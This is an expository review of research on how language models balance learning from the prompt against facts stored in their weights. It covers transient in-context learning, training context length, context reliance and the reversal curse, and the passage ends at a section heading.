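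The two strategies share b and c, which appear in both of their errors, so learning them for one strategy helps the other. The strategies compete through the last term, which is zero only if a or d is zero. The final preference depends on m. Because the two errors are multiplied, perfecting either strategy brings the product to zero if m is zero, but only the hybrid can do so if m is positive. The speed of learning depends on the lengths of the vectors rather than on any one term, because longer vectors take longer to learn. In the main simulation, d has 160 numbers, the other vectors have 20 each, and m = k = 0.1.

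We can see why in-context learning fades by assuming that b and c are already correct. Write a = y a\* and d = x d\*, and scale the correct vectors to length 1. The loss becomes

L = ((1 − y)² + m)(1 − x)² + k x² y²

When the model has learned in-context learning but not the hybrid, y = 1, x = 0 and the loss is m. The slope in x is −2m, so training increases x. Once x is above zero, the competition term pushes y down, which makes a larger x more useful. With m = k = 0.1, this continues until y = 0, x = 1 and the loss is zero. If m = 0, the loss is already zero at the start and nothing changes. This simplified version also implies that strong competition can protect the strategy that comes first. With k = 1 and m = 0.01, training gets stuck with x near 0.01 and y near 1. (The simplification and this last result are not in the paper.)

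The full simulation reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning, but this is weak evidence for the model because its designers chose the terms to produce that pattern. The simulation also showed the hybrid's error rising briefly while in-context learning was forming. Singh and colleagues then went back to the real transformer's loss curve and found a similar bump, which is better evidence for the model.

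### What decides which strategy wins

Other researchers have proposed more general rules. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, argue that a model comes to use whichever strategy has the lower error on a given input. Even the best in-weights predictor needs examples. If it has seen an input Nₓ times and there are C possible labels, its loss exceeds the minimum by about

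(C − 1)/2 × ln(Nₓ)/Nₓ

With ten labels, this is about 1.0 nat after 10 examples, 0.2 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. Their in-context predictor doesn't need to have seen the input before, but its error never reaches zero if the prompt also contains irrelevant labels. The in-context predictor is therefore better for rare inputs, but in-weights learning usually overtakes it as examples accumulate. In their experiments, small transformers lost in-context learning sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and kept it when the inputs were noisy enough to make memorisation difficult. The confidence threshold for the biographies works similarly, since it also depends on how often the weights are wrong compared with the prompt.

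Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, emphasise speed. Their models learn labels (+1 or −1) for K random items, with N labelled items in each prompt. In a simplified version, an attention head does the in-context learning, a feed-forward network does the memorising, and the model adds their outputs. In-context learning depends on β, which controls how sharply attention picks out the matching item, and w, which controls how much its label affects the answer:

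dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

Here c₁ is the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. As memorisation improves, c₁ shrinks and in-context learning develops more slowly, even though the two strategies share no parts. If memorisation finishes first, in-context learning never develops.

The time needed to memorise K items grew roughly as K^0.7, while the time needed to learn to use the prompt is proportional to N, the number of items per prompt. In-context learning should therefore develop first if K is above a threshold proportional to N^1.43, and the exponent measured in full transformers was 1.41. With 100 items per prompt, the threshold was about 10,000 items. The feed-forward network could memorise at least 50,000, so it had not run out of capacity. Near the threshold, models that differed only in their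 random seed either developed in-context learning fairly early or not at all.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that both speed and capacity matter. They trained transformers to predict the next symbol in long sequences of ten different symbols. Each sequence follows one of a set of random rules, which give the probability of the next symbol from the current one. A model trained on fewer than about 94 rules memorised them. With more rules, it first learned to estimate the probabilities from the prompt, and later switched to memorised rules unless there were more than roughly 7,000. That upper limit is extrapolated from how long smaller sets took.

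Slowing the learning of the induction circuit, without changing the model's size, roughly doubled the lower threshold. Making memorisation easier, by telling the model which rule was in use, raised the threshold tenfold. The relative speed at which the model learns the two strategies therefore sets the lower threshold. The upper threshold seems to reflect capacity, since in a stripped-down model it depended mainly on the size of the vector that identifies the rule and the depth of the feed-forward network that uses it. The memorising strategy in these experiments also uses the prompt to work out which stored rule applies, so it is closer to the hybrid than to recall with no supporting text.

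Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, set circuits aside and treat the model's output as a weighted average of two ideal predictors, one that has memorised the training tasks and one that generalises to new tasks. The log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

where N is now the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity, and γ and α are constants. Simplicity matters most early in training, so the model generalises. As evidence accumulates, the difference in loss takes over. After fitting three constants (one of them inside ΔC), the experimenters could predict the transformers' outputs very well, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression.

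Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch, N = (ΔC/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)). More tasks make memorisation more complex and usually reduce its advantage, so the switch time grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues estimated complexity from the trained networks, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing code and data for the ideal predictors.

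### Where the explanations disagree

These accounts overlap a great deal, but they make different predictions about what happens if training leaves in-context learning as the only solution. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found that in-weights learning came first in a small attention-only model. They proved that it then reduces the gradient available to the in-context circuit to a fraction

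f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

of its normal size. Here f_r is the share of queries about tokens too rare to memorise, and f_v is the share of other queries whose answer differs from the usual one. If f_r is 0.1 and f_v is 0.05, only 14.5% of the gradient remains. (If the relevant pair appears b times in the prompt, the gradient is about b times larger, which helps explain why bursty data are useful.) In-context learning should therefore develop fastest with no rival, whereas Singh and colleagues found that it got stuck.

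Both results can be right, because the two models differ in what the strategies share. In Musat and colleagues' model, memorised answers go directly from the input token to the output, so learning them trains nothing that the induction circuit uses. In the image model, learning the hybrid strategy trains layer 2, which in-context learning also uses. Whether a competing strategy helps or hinders in-context learning would then depend on how much of the circuit the two share. Musat and colleagues saw a related effect in a three-layer model, where any two layers can form an induction circuit. The initial weights determined which circuit formed. The boundary between initial weights that led to different circuits was sharp when the circuits used the same layer in different ways, but not when they shared a first-layer head.

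Which strategy a model learns first probably depends on the data. Musat and colleagues' model had to memorise only fixed pairs of common tokens, whereas the image model had to learn labels for varied drawings from 12,800 classes. Models trained on ordinary text likewise learn common word pairs before they learn to copy from the prompt, and rare facts afterwards.

The explanations also differ on why in-context learning fades. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, it lasts indefinitely unless training penalises large attention weights. In the toy model, it fades without such a penalty, given only a small final advantage for the hybrid and competition over layer 1. Singh and colleagues list no weight decay among their training settings, which suggests that a penalty isn't always necessary. Comparing runs of the same transformer with and without the penalty would test this more directly.

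The trade-off between loss and complexity does not easily explain the result of Gibson and colleagues' first intervention. Slowing one circuit changed which strategy won, although it made neither strategy more complex or less accurate. Wurgaft and colleagues could fit new constants to the altered training, but their formula would not have predicted the change. It seems best to treat the formula as an accurate summary of behaviour under normal training, and the race between circuits as a cause of that behaviour.

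### Keeping in-context learning

According to the toy model, in-context learning should last if it is learned faster than the hybrid and eventually becomes just as accurate. Singh and colleagues tried to create these conditions by making one of the labelled images identical to the query, so that in-context learning no longer had to match two different drawings. In-context learning then lasted. When they repeated the experiment with a 12-layer transformer that had feed-forward layers, in-context learning was still strong at the end of training, whereas it had begun to fade in the version without the identical image. These results also fit the accounts of Chan and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues, in which the switch to memorisation depends on memorisation having a lower final error.

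In the biographies, false values in the opening paragraphs gave recall a final advantage over reading, which plays the same role as m. Without these errors, the model continued to follow the prompt, as one might expect, since a document about a person normally repeats the name exactly.

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve a stricter ability, which they call structural in-context learning. A model has it if it can still use the context when a random vector replaces a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. People can similarly tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without knowing the word. The internal states of BERT-style language models at first distinguished nouns from adjectives in such sentences even with random embeddings, but this ability disappeared early in training. A similar loss occurred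 in Pythia-1.4B.

Their remedy is to reset all the token embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps, so that the model cannot rely on what it has stored there. In a small synthetic task, this preserved structural in-context learning but prevented the model from memorising common tokens. Resetting the embeddings only during the first part of training let the model use memorised information for common tokens and context for rare and new ones. Singh and colleagues had proposed L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, in 2023 to preserve ordinary in-context learning, but it did not preserve the structural kind.

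Anand and colleagues also adapted the method for a model that had already been trained. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random embeddings and restoring the original embeddings after each update. The model became much better at simple syllogisms about unknown tokens and performed about the same on ordinary ones.

None of these tests involved recalling facts. Resetting embeddings during pretraining could badly damage recall, because the recall circuit uses a person's name to find stored facts, and new embeddings would change the representation of the name that later layers receive. Stopping the resets early might avoid this, but the model would have less time to learn facts. Resets may also address a different problem from that of reading about unknown people, whose names usually consist of familiar word pieces. A model could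 fail on random embeddings and still read about Bertil Amos Quenneville without difficulty.

### From labels to facts

Chan and colleagues ran the most direct test with facts. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live, four with real names and cities and four with invented ones. The model learned all the real pairs and half of the invented ones. They then added a sentence to each question that placed the person in a different city. The original model always followed this sentence, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised city, and even when it didn't, it gave that city a higher probability than the original model had. Since they asked only about people in the fine-tuning data, the result shows a change in which source the model prefers, but not whether the model became worse at using information in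 the prompt about other people.

Evidence also comes from ordinary pretraining. Anand and colleagues gave the BERT-style models sentences with words in the wrong places, like "The happy is dog". As training went on, the models' internal states reflected the position of "happy" less and its usual part of speech more. On normal sentences, the benefit of context faded faster for common words than for rare ones, as the relative-error account predicts.

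Of this work's findings, the dependence on relative accuracy therefore carries over best. In the biographies, too, the model relied more on its weights when people appeared often or paragraphs were unreliable, while people who appeared rarely helped it keep using the prompt.

The hybrid strategy is less likely to matter for factual recall. A biography that opens with Tarkington's birthplace forces the model to predict "Tampere" before the word has appeared, so training favors learning to recall the fact without seeing it in the prompt. The image model never had to predict an answer that had not yet appeared, and it also lacked feed-forward layers. When Singh and colleagues added them, the main result was similar, but with five images per class, in-context learning disappeared and then returned. With few classes and few images, the model learned much more pure in-weights recall.

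Still, a model might partly rely on something like the hybrid when it reads about unseen people. If it used its weights to choose among the three cities in Kim and colleagues' test, it would have no useful information about an unseen person. This could explain the final score of 31.5% just as well as indiscriminate copying does.

It is also unclear whether recall and reading share parts as the strategies in the image model do. The shift of attention in the biography model suggests they might, but the runs with 100,000 people show no sign that learning to read helps recall. Swapping layers between checkpoints of the biography model would be a good test. If late layers from a model that has stopped reading still work with early layers from one that reads well, much of the reading circuit has survived.

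## Why informative context during training can reduce what is stored in the weights

In the biographies that Kim and colleagues used, the model could copy a restated fact without having stored it. Ordinary long documents may allow the same copying. A novel might mention a character's home town forty times after introducing it, and a model with the whole novel in its context can copy the name each time. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, proposed that training on long, informative text therefore leads a model to store less in its weights and depend more on the prompt. They call this dependence "context addiction". A model with this dependence does well when the prompt contains useful text and badly when that text is missing or misleading.

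A model could do badly without supporting text either because it never stored the facts or because it stored them but has learned to look for answers in the prompt. Most of the evidence is consistent with both explanations.

### Longer windows in pretraining

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. For training, developers cut text into pieces of this length, and the model predicts each token from the earlier ones in the same piece. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters from scratch, with windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. They used only books of at least 65,536 tokens from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, so that a longer window would contain more of the same book and not several unrelated ones. Every model trained on 10 billion tokens, in four passes through the same 2.5 billion.

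The finished models were tested on short inputs with no extra text. Accuracy on 11 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, medicine and common sense, rose as the training window grew to about 2,048 tokens, then fell at longer windows. Accuracy on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, peaked at the same point, while loss on ordinary text was lowest at about 8,192 tokens. All four model sizes showed this pattern, as did the 259-million-parameter model with two other ways of encoding token positions.

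The hypothesis predicts the decline after the peak, but the SuperGLUE scores are harder to reconcile with it. Uzunoglu and colleagues included SuperGLUE because it does not mainly test factual recall. If longer windows lowered scores by reducing stored knowledge, we might expect the multiple-choice scores to start falling before the SuperGLUE scores.

The length of the test inputs could explain both declines. The multiple-choice questions average 65 tokens. When training uses a 512-token window, about 13% of predictions have fewer than 65 tokens of earlier text. That share falls to 3% with a window of 2,048 tokens and 0.2% with 32,768. (These percentages are not in the paper.) A model trained with long windows therefore gets very little practice at answering from short inputs, regardless of how much knowledge is stored in its weights.

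The results for ordinary text support this explanation. Sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, average 28 tokens, and the best window for them was 512 tokens. For passages from two other collections, averaging 88 and 504 tokens, the best windows were 2,048 and 8,192. Across all five kinds of test, the best window was roughly 15 to 32 times the average length of the input. Uzunoglu and colleagues offer this relationship as a possible reason why the peaks differ.

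Unequal computing power is less of a problem, because the models with long windows did worse despite using more of it. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so longer windows need more computation. The 259-million-parameter model took 28 GPU hours with the shortest window and 83 with the longest. But results can differ when the amount of computation is fixed. In *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025) fixed it for models of 125 million parameters trained on 100 million words of text. They found that longer windows were often better, and that the best length depended on the task and the architecture.

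Two other features of the experiment make it hard to interpret. Each training step used about a million tokens. That made a batch of 2,048 pieces of text with the shortest window but only 32 with the longest, so the long-window models learned from less varied batches. The models were also small and trained on old books, so they may have been close to guessing on many of the questions, some of which come from medical exams. If so, small changes in general fluency could affect the scores as much as changes in knowledge.

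Most importantly, the tests did not include questions about facts from the training books. A direct test, which nobody seems to have run, would insert invented people like Odalys Wren Tarkington into the books, mention each several times, and measure recall from the weights for each window length.

### Other reasons why longer windows can hurt

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SkyLadder*, also found that shorter windows gave better models for the same number of training tokens. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, with windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Short windows kept their advantage even when each window was filled with randomly chosen documents. Such documents are mostly unrelated and rarely contain each other's facts, so the information abundance hypothesis gives little reason to expect longer windows to make the models worse.

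Zhu and colleagues got better results by starting with a context window of 32 tokens and lengthening it steadily to 8,192 over about the first 64 billion of 100 billion training tokens. Across their experiments, gradual lengthening raised scores on common benchmarks by up to 3.7%, and the models matched or outperformed ordinary ones on long texts. This might work because a model stores facts before it can look them up, or because short inputs are easier to learn from at first. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that a model can learn to handle long inputs without doing much worse on short ones.

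Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, explain the peak without any shift from the weights to the prompt. They split the loss of a model with a window of l tokens into two parts:

H(P, Q_l) = H(P, P_l) + KL(P_l, Q_l)

The loss of a trained model Q_l, measured on text from the true distribution P, is the sum of two parts. The first is the loss of P_l, the best possible predictor that sees l tokens. It falls as the window grows, because more text carries more information. The second is the gap between Q_l and P_l, which grows with the window because the model has more to learn about how distant text affects the next token. The total is lowest at some intermediate length.

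More training data shrinks the gap, so the best window should get longer. Shi and colleagues confirmed this with small GPT-2 models trained on 200 to 750 million tokens. Uzunoglu and colleagues regard this account as complementary to theirs, and both could be right, but their pretraining results come from only one corpus size and so cannot show how much each contributes. Adding more text of the same kind should move the peak in closed-book accuracy to longer windows if the main problem is the difficulty of learning, but it should help much less if informative context removes the need to store facts.

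Larger models show a similar decline. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared long-window and short-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and of OLMo 3, with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. The long-window versions were significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. However, developers made the long-window versions by training the short-window ones further, so the difference could come from the extra training rather than the longer window.

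### Relevant and irrelevant text in fine-tuning

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology, and tested them on other questions from the same field. To control for length, they put eight short documents before every training question, each a single sentence written by a Gemini model. None, four or all eight of the documents were relevant and supported the right answer. The rest came from a different field, such as health for a law question.

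The table gives average accuracy over the four fields. The arrows run from models trained with no relevant documents to models trained with eight.

| Model | No documents, before fine-tuning | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.4% | 28.6 → 23.2% | 47.7 → 73.8% | 25.6 → 8.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.7% | 40.6 → 37.0% | 68.5 → 79.6% | 32.2 → 17.7% |
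| Qwen3-4B | 50.0% | 54.4 → 49.1% | 81.2 → 87.8% | 39.0 → 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 57.6 → 55.9% | 84.1 → 89.7% | 41.5 → 23.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.5% | 64.7 → 58.4% | 86.3 → 89.8% | 43.0 → 28.5% |

Training with relevant documents improved accuracy by 3.5 to 26 points when the test also supplied supporting documents. It lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 6.3 points when the test supplied no documents and by 14.5 to 18 points when it supplied misleading ones. The drop without documents was statistically significant for every model except the 8-billion-parameter one. Training with four relevant documents was enough to produce much of the effect. When tested with misleading documents, for example, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 22.2% after training with four relevant documents and 22.3% after training with eight.

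This is good evidence that relevance matters, because the training data for every model had eight sentences before each question. But it is weak evidence about storage, because the test questions were not in the fine-tuning data. Except where questions overlapped, the models could not learn the answers during fine-tuning. When they answered without documents, they were mostly using what they had learned in pretraining. A lower score therefore suggests that fine-tuning made them worse at using that knowledge, or failed to make them better. The smallest model trained with relevant documents scored about the same as before fine-tuning, so it had only failed to improve. The largest scored about five points lower than before.

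The drop with misleading documents was large because relevant documents had always supported the right answer in training, so the models, like the one trained on error-free biographies, did not learn to discount them. Mixing some misleading documents into the fine-tuning data might well reduce the drop. Developers face a related choice when deciding whether to include passages in instruction-tuning examples.

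### What the theorem proves

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the least information that the weights have to hold. Let τ stand for the facts behind the training text, such as where each person was born, and let W be the weights. I(W; τ) is the amount of information that the weights carry about those facts. R_k is the average error of a model that sees k tokens of input. The least information needed to keep the error at or below ρ is

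I_k(ρ) = inf I(W; τ), subject to R_k ≤ ρ

where "inf" means the smallest value (or the limit of the smallest values) over all possible ways of setting the weights and making predictions from them. The theorem is that for any longer input of m tokens,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

The proof is short:

1. Take any model that keeps its error at or below ρ with k tokens of input.
2. Build a model for m tokens that has the same weights. It ignores all the input except the k tokens that the first model would have seen, and then predicts in the same way.
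3. The second model makes the same predictions, so it has the same error. Its weights are also the same, so they hold the same information.
4. Every solution for k tokens therefore has a counterpart for m tokens. Having more solutions to choose from cannot raise the minimum.

The proof requires the long input to contain the short one, as it does when developers cut the same text into longer pieces.

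The longer-context model in the proof stores exactly as much as the shorter-context one, so the theorem is compatible with extra text making no difference at all. Whether the minimum actually falls depends on what the extra text contains. Suppose the only fact is Tarkington's birthplace, drawn evenly from 200 cities, and that we allow no errors. Without helpful text, the weights must hold about 5.3 nats. If the extra text always gives her birthplace, they need hold nothing. But if it does so in only half of the documents, the minimum is still 5.3 nats, because the model also has to be right about the other half. (This example is not in the paper.)

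The theorem also doesn't show that trained models store less. It gives the minimum a model must store to reach a fixed error, but training does not stop at a fixed error, and the usual loss does not penalize a model for storing facts it could have looked up. Storing a fact still helps a model predict its first mention, as it did with the opening paragraphs of the biographies. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore present the theorem as describing what longer context makes possible.

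### Gradients and parts of the model

Uzunoglu and colleagues studied training by measuring gradients, which indicate how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. They first trained tiny models on four kinds of puzzle, with varying numbers of solved examples in the prompt. For operations on binary strings and strings of letters, more examples made the models depend more on whether the examples were correct, but this dependence changed little for digit-by-digit arithmetic and a simple cipher.

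Average gradients over training shrank significantly only for the two kinds of puzzle where dependence grew. Uzunoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples offered an easier solution than learning the rule. That is plausible, but gradients usually shrink as the loss falls, so they may be smaller just because the models succeeded sooner. Four kinds of puzzle is also a small sample for establishing a correlation.

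They then compared gradients in the feed-forward layers with those in attention. In pretraining, the ratio of feed-forward to attention gradients fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 each time the window doubled. In fine-tuning, the ratio was lower with eight relevant documents than with none in all 20 combinations of model and field, and the difference was significant in 19. However, this comparison can't separate the effect of relevant text from the effect of having any text, so a comparison with eight irrelevant documents would have been more informative.

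A smaller gradient also doesn't necessarily mean less learning. The pretraining runs used AdamW, a training method that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. If all the gradients in the feed-forward layers halve, the updates stay about the same size. The ratio is therefore a weak measure of how much each part of the model changes, and an even weaker measure of how many facts are stored.

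The strongest evidence about the mechanism comes from fine-tuning only one type of model component. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with eight relevant documents, updating only the attention modules or only the feed-forward layers. The figures show how much higher or lower accuracy was when they updated attention.

| Model | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
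|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.9 points | +4.5 points | −5.9 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.9 points | +9.0 points | −10.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.9 points | +2.2 points | −12.0 points |

Updating attention made the models depend more on both correct and incorrect documents. Without documents, the differences were small, and only the one for the largest model was significant. The experiment shows that changes to attention can make a model depend more on the prompt, but not that longer windows in pretraining leave fewer facts in the feed-forward layers. That inference is especially uncertain for Qwen models, because Choe and colleagues found that their early attention layers contributed a lot to recall.

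### Facts that depend on the text before them

Text that comes before a fact in a training passage can also interfere with recall when it does not contain the answer. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on short passages that each contained several new facts, then asked about the facts one at a time. The later a fact appeared in its passage, the worse the models recalled it. The overlap between their answers and the correct ones fell by up to 56%.

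The weights did store the later facts, but training had made the preceding text part of the cue for recalling them. When Zhou and colleagues put that text back in front of the question, the probability of the right answer almost recovered, although they had made sure that the restored text did not contain the answer. They call this dependence on preceding text "context reliance".

They show how this can arise in a simplified one-layer model after a single training step. Suppose that when the model learns the fact, nearly all the attention goes to two earlier tokens, a relevant one p (such as the person's name) and an incidental one q. Training links the new answer to the combination of p and q. If q gets δ times as much attention as p, and the step size is η, the scores are as follows.

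| Tokens in the prompt | Score of the new answer | Score of an old answer linked to p |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | η | 1/(1 + δ²) |
| p only | η/√(1 + δ²) | 1/√(1 + δ²) |

With δ = 1 and η = 0.8, the new answer scores higher than the old one (0.8 to 0.5) when both tokens are present, but lower (0.57 to 0.71) when q is missing. Zhou and colleagues chose the strength of the old answer and the step size to produce this reversal, so the example shows only that context reliance is possible. In their experiments with the language models, though, context reliance persisted after more training steps and was worse in larger models.

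Two obvious remedies failed. Training on each sentence separately slightly improved recall of later facts but worsened recall of earlier ones, perhaps because words like "he" no longer had anything to refer to. Paraphrasing the passages worsened recall at every position. This is surprising because Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on biographies with varied wording and sentence order greatly improved recall. If the paraphrases kept the facts in their original order, each fact would still have followed much the same information, which might explain the difference.

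A more successful method, COIN, penalizes the model when its prediction from the last few tokens (five or ten, depending on the model) differs from its prediction from the whole preceding passage. Between the earliest and latest facts, the overlap with correct answers fell by 41.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and by 22.9% with COIN. Training a model to do without distant text therefore made its recall depend less on that text, which is fairly direct evidence that the dependence came from how it was trained.

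Context reliance might also explain part of the decline with longer windows in pretraining. A model could store just as many facts but associate them with more of the surrounding text, making them harder to recall from a short question. Adding text from the original book to the question, without the answer, would test this. If recall improved much more in models trained with long windows than in those trained with short ones, the decline would come from difficulty recalling facts rather than from storing fewer of them.

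### Recall within long prompts

A longer prompt can change whether a trained model uses the prompt or its stored knowledge, without changing its weights. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral and Llama models passages that either agreed or conflicted with what the models recalled, and added irrelevant text to lengthen the prompts. The models used the passage less often when it conflicted with their stored knowledge, and this gap grew with prompt length, to as much as 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B. A conflicting passage could be about a different person with the same name, such as a speed skater instead of a famous table tennis player. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be reasonable guesses about which person the question meant.

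Fu and colleagues then tested STRING, a method that helps models find information in long prompts. It replaces large distances between tokens with smaller ones that were more common in training, and it needs no further training. STRING improved answers when the prompt contained the right information. But when the prompt was irrelevant or only seemed useful, the models more often took a wrong answer from it and failed to give the right one from memory. Since the weights didn't change, STRING must have suppressed the use of stored knowledge without removing any of it.

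Other results show that models can combine knowledge from their weights with information in a long prompt. Fu and colleagues asked questions such as what a certain book's author's favourite thing was. The model had to recall the author from its weights, then find that person's favourite thing in the prompt. If the prompt contained only one favourite thing, a model could succeed by copying it, so they added up to three belonging to other people. With all three added and enough room for a full answer, Llama 3.1 scored 74.4% with 8 billion parameters and 74.7% with 70 billion. Qwen2.5 improved much more with size, from 77.0% with 7 billion parameters to 98.9% with 72 billion.

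A version of Qwen2.5 7B made for prompts of up to a million tokens scored 79.4% on prompts limited to 128,000 tokens, slightly above the ordinary version's 77.0%. With prompts of up to a million tokens, it scored only 43.2%. Adapting a model to longer prompts therefore doesn't necessarily damage its recall of well-known writers, even if very long prompts make it harder to combine what it recalls with information in the prompt.

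## Why a fact usable in one way may be unusable in another

Models trained on passages that each stated several new facts could recall some of those facts only when the question followed the same text as in training. Recall can also depend on the direction of the question. A model that learned "Plato taught Aristotle" in training can usually say whom Plato taught but may be unable to say who taught Aristotle, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. A model with the sentence in its prompt can answer the second question.

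Part of the cause is that models learn by predicting the next token. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes, training on "A is B" reinforces predicting B from text that contains A, but not A from text that contains B. The arithmetic of a key-value memory leads to the same result. Suppose training stores the sentence by adding

u_Aristotle e_Platoᵀ

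to a weight matrix W. Multiplying W by the vector for Plato then returns "Aristotle". Multiplying it by the vector for Aristotle returns almost nothing, because that vector is nearly at right angles to the one for Plato. The reverse question needs a separate term, u_Plato e_Aristotleᵀ, which the sentence does not train. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model trained only on forward statements. The right answer to a reverse question scores no higher than any wrong one.

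### The same facts in the prompt and in training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts either by fine-tuning it on a dataset or by putting the same dataset in its prompt. They then measured which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt because the model performed worse with very long prompts.

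One dataset, from the 2024 paper that named the reversal curse, describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description in training, and the test gave the description and four possible names. The model was almost always right when the dataset was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

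Random guessing would score about 25%, so the fine-tuned model did worse than chance. It had learned to prefer names that followed descriptions in training, and these belonged to other celebrities. The score therefore reflects this bias as well as a missing link from description to name.

The prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on other tests. It still helped with reversing nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but less. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model also got much worse at using the prompt, so unfamiliar words probably explain part of the difference. On simple syllogisms, fine-tuning beat chance, but the prompt worked much better.

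Their most realistic dataset had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Models fine-tuned on these articles got some reversals right. If an article says that birds include eagles, the model may work out that eagles are birds from other articles that say eagles have wings. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better for reversals and syllogisms, but it hardly helped with categories for which the articles gave only the parent category. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the articles in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

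Fine-tuning also has an advantage when there are many examples of one rule. When models had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, adding examples kept improving fine-tuning but barely changed performance from the prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on artificial languages beat learning from 32 examples in the prompt when the test used the same language as the examples. Repeating examples in the prompt made performance worse.

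Models don't always generalise better from the prompt than from fine-tuning. The prompt's advantage is clearest when a question requires drawing a new conclusion from a particular statement. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* suggests this may be because fine-tuning suppresses input features that don't help with the training task, while in-context learning preserves them.

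### Information that training never asks for

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. The title comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty. When the rats later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water they had passed, which showed that they had learned where it was before this was of any use to them.

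Let x be a text, t a question about it and f(x, t) the answer. Training on one question, t, need not teach the model to answer a different question, t′, even if the same text answers both. The Plato example has four cases:

| Text in the prompt | Question | Expected result after training on the forward fact |
|---|---|---|
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who did Plato teach? | right |
| none | Who did Plato teach? | right |
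| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who taught Aristotle? | right |
| none | Who taught Aristotle? | usually wrong |

The model fails in the last case even though it can recall the fact and can reverse it when the sentence is in the prompt. Training changes the weights to reduce errors on the text as written, and a question that never appears in that text adds no error. When the sentence is in the prompt, all of it is still available when the question arrives, so attention can go from either name to the other.

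Lampinen and colleagues tested this account with transformers trained from scratch. One dataset had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse. The models saw all 20,000 forward facts, 19,800 of the reversals, and documents that stated a fact in both directions. They still scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, so lack of practice at reversing facts cannot explain the failure.

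The other main dataset had 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaces 40 input symbols with other symbols. Some documents defined a codebook, some used one to encode a string, and some did both. For certain codebooks, a few symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded string. The models could recite these definitions and could use them when they were in the prompt, but otherwise they almost never encoded those few symbols correctly. This failure involves no change of direction, which supports the idea that the reversal curse belongs to a wider class of failures.

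Models can still use stored information to answer new questions if related facts help identify the answer. On a larger version of the animal dataset, models did fairly well on reversals when similar entities shared many properties. They did worse when Lampinen and colleagues chose the wrong answers so that these associations no longer singled out the right one.

### Three remedies

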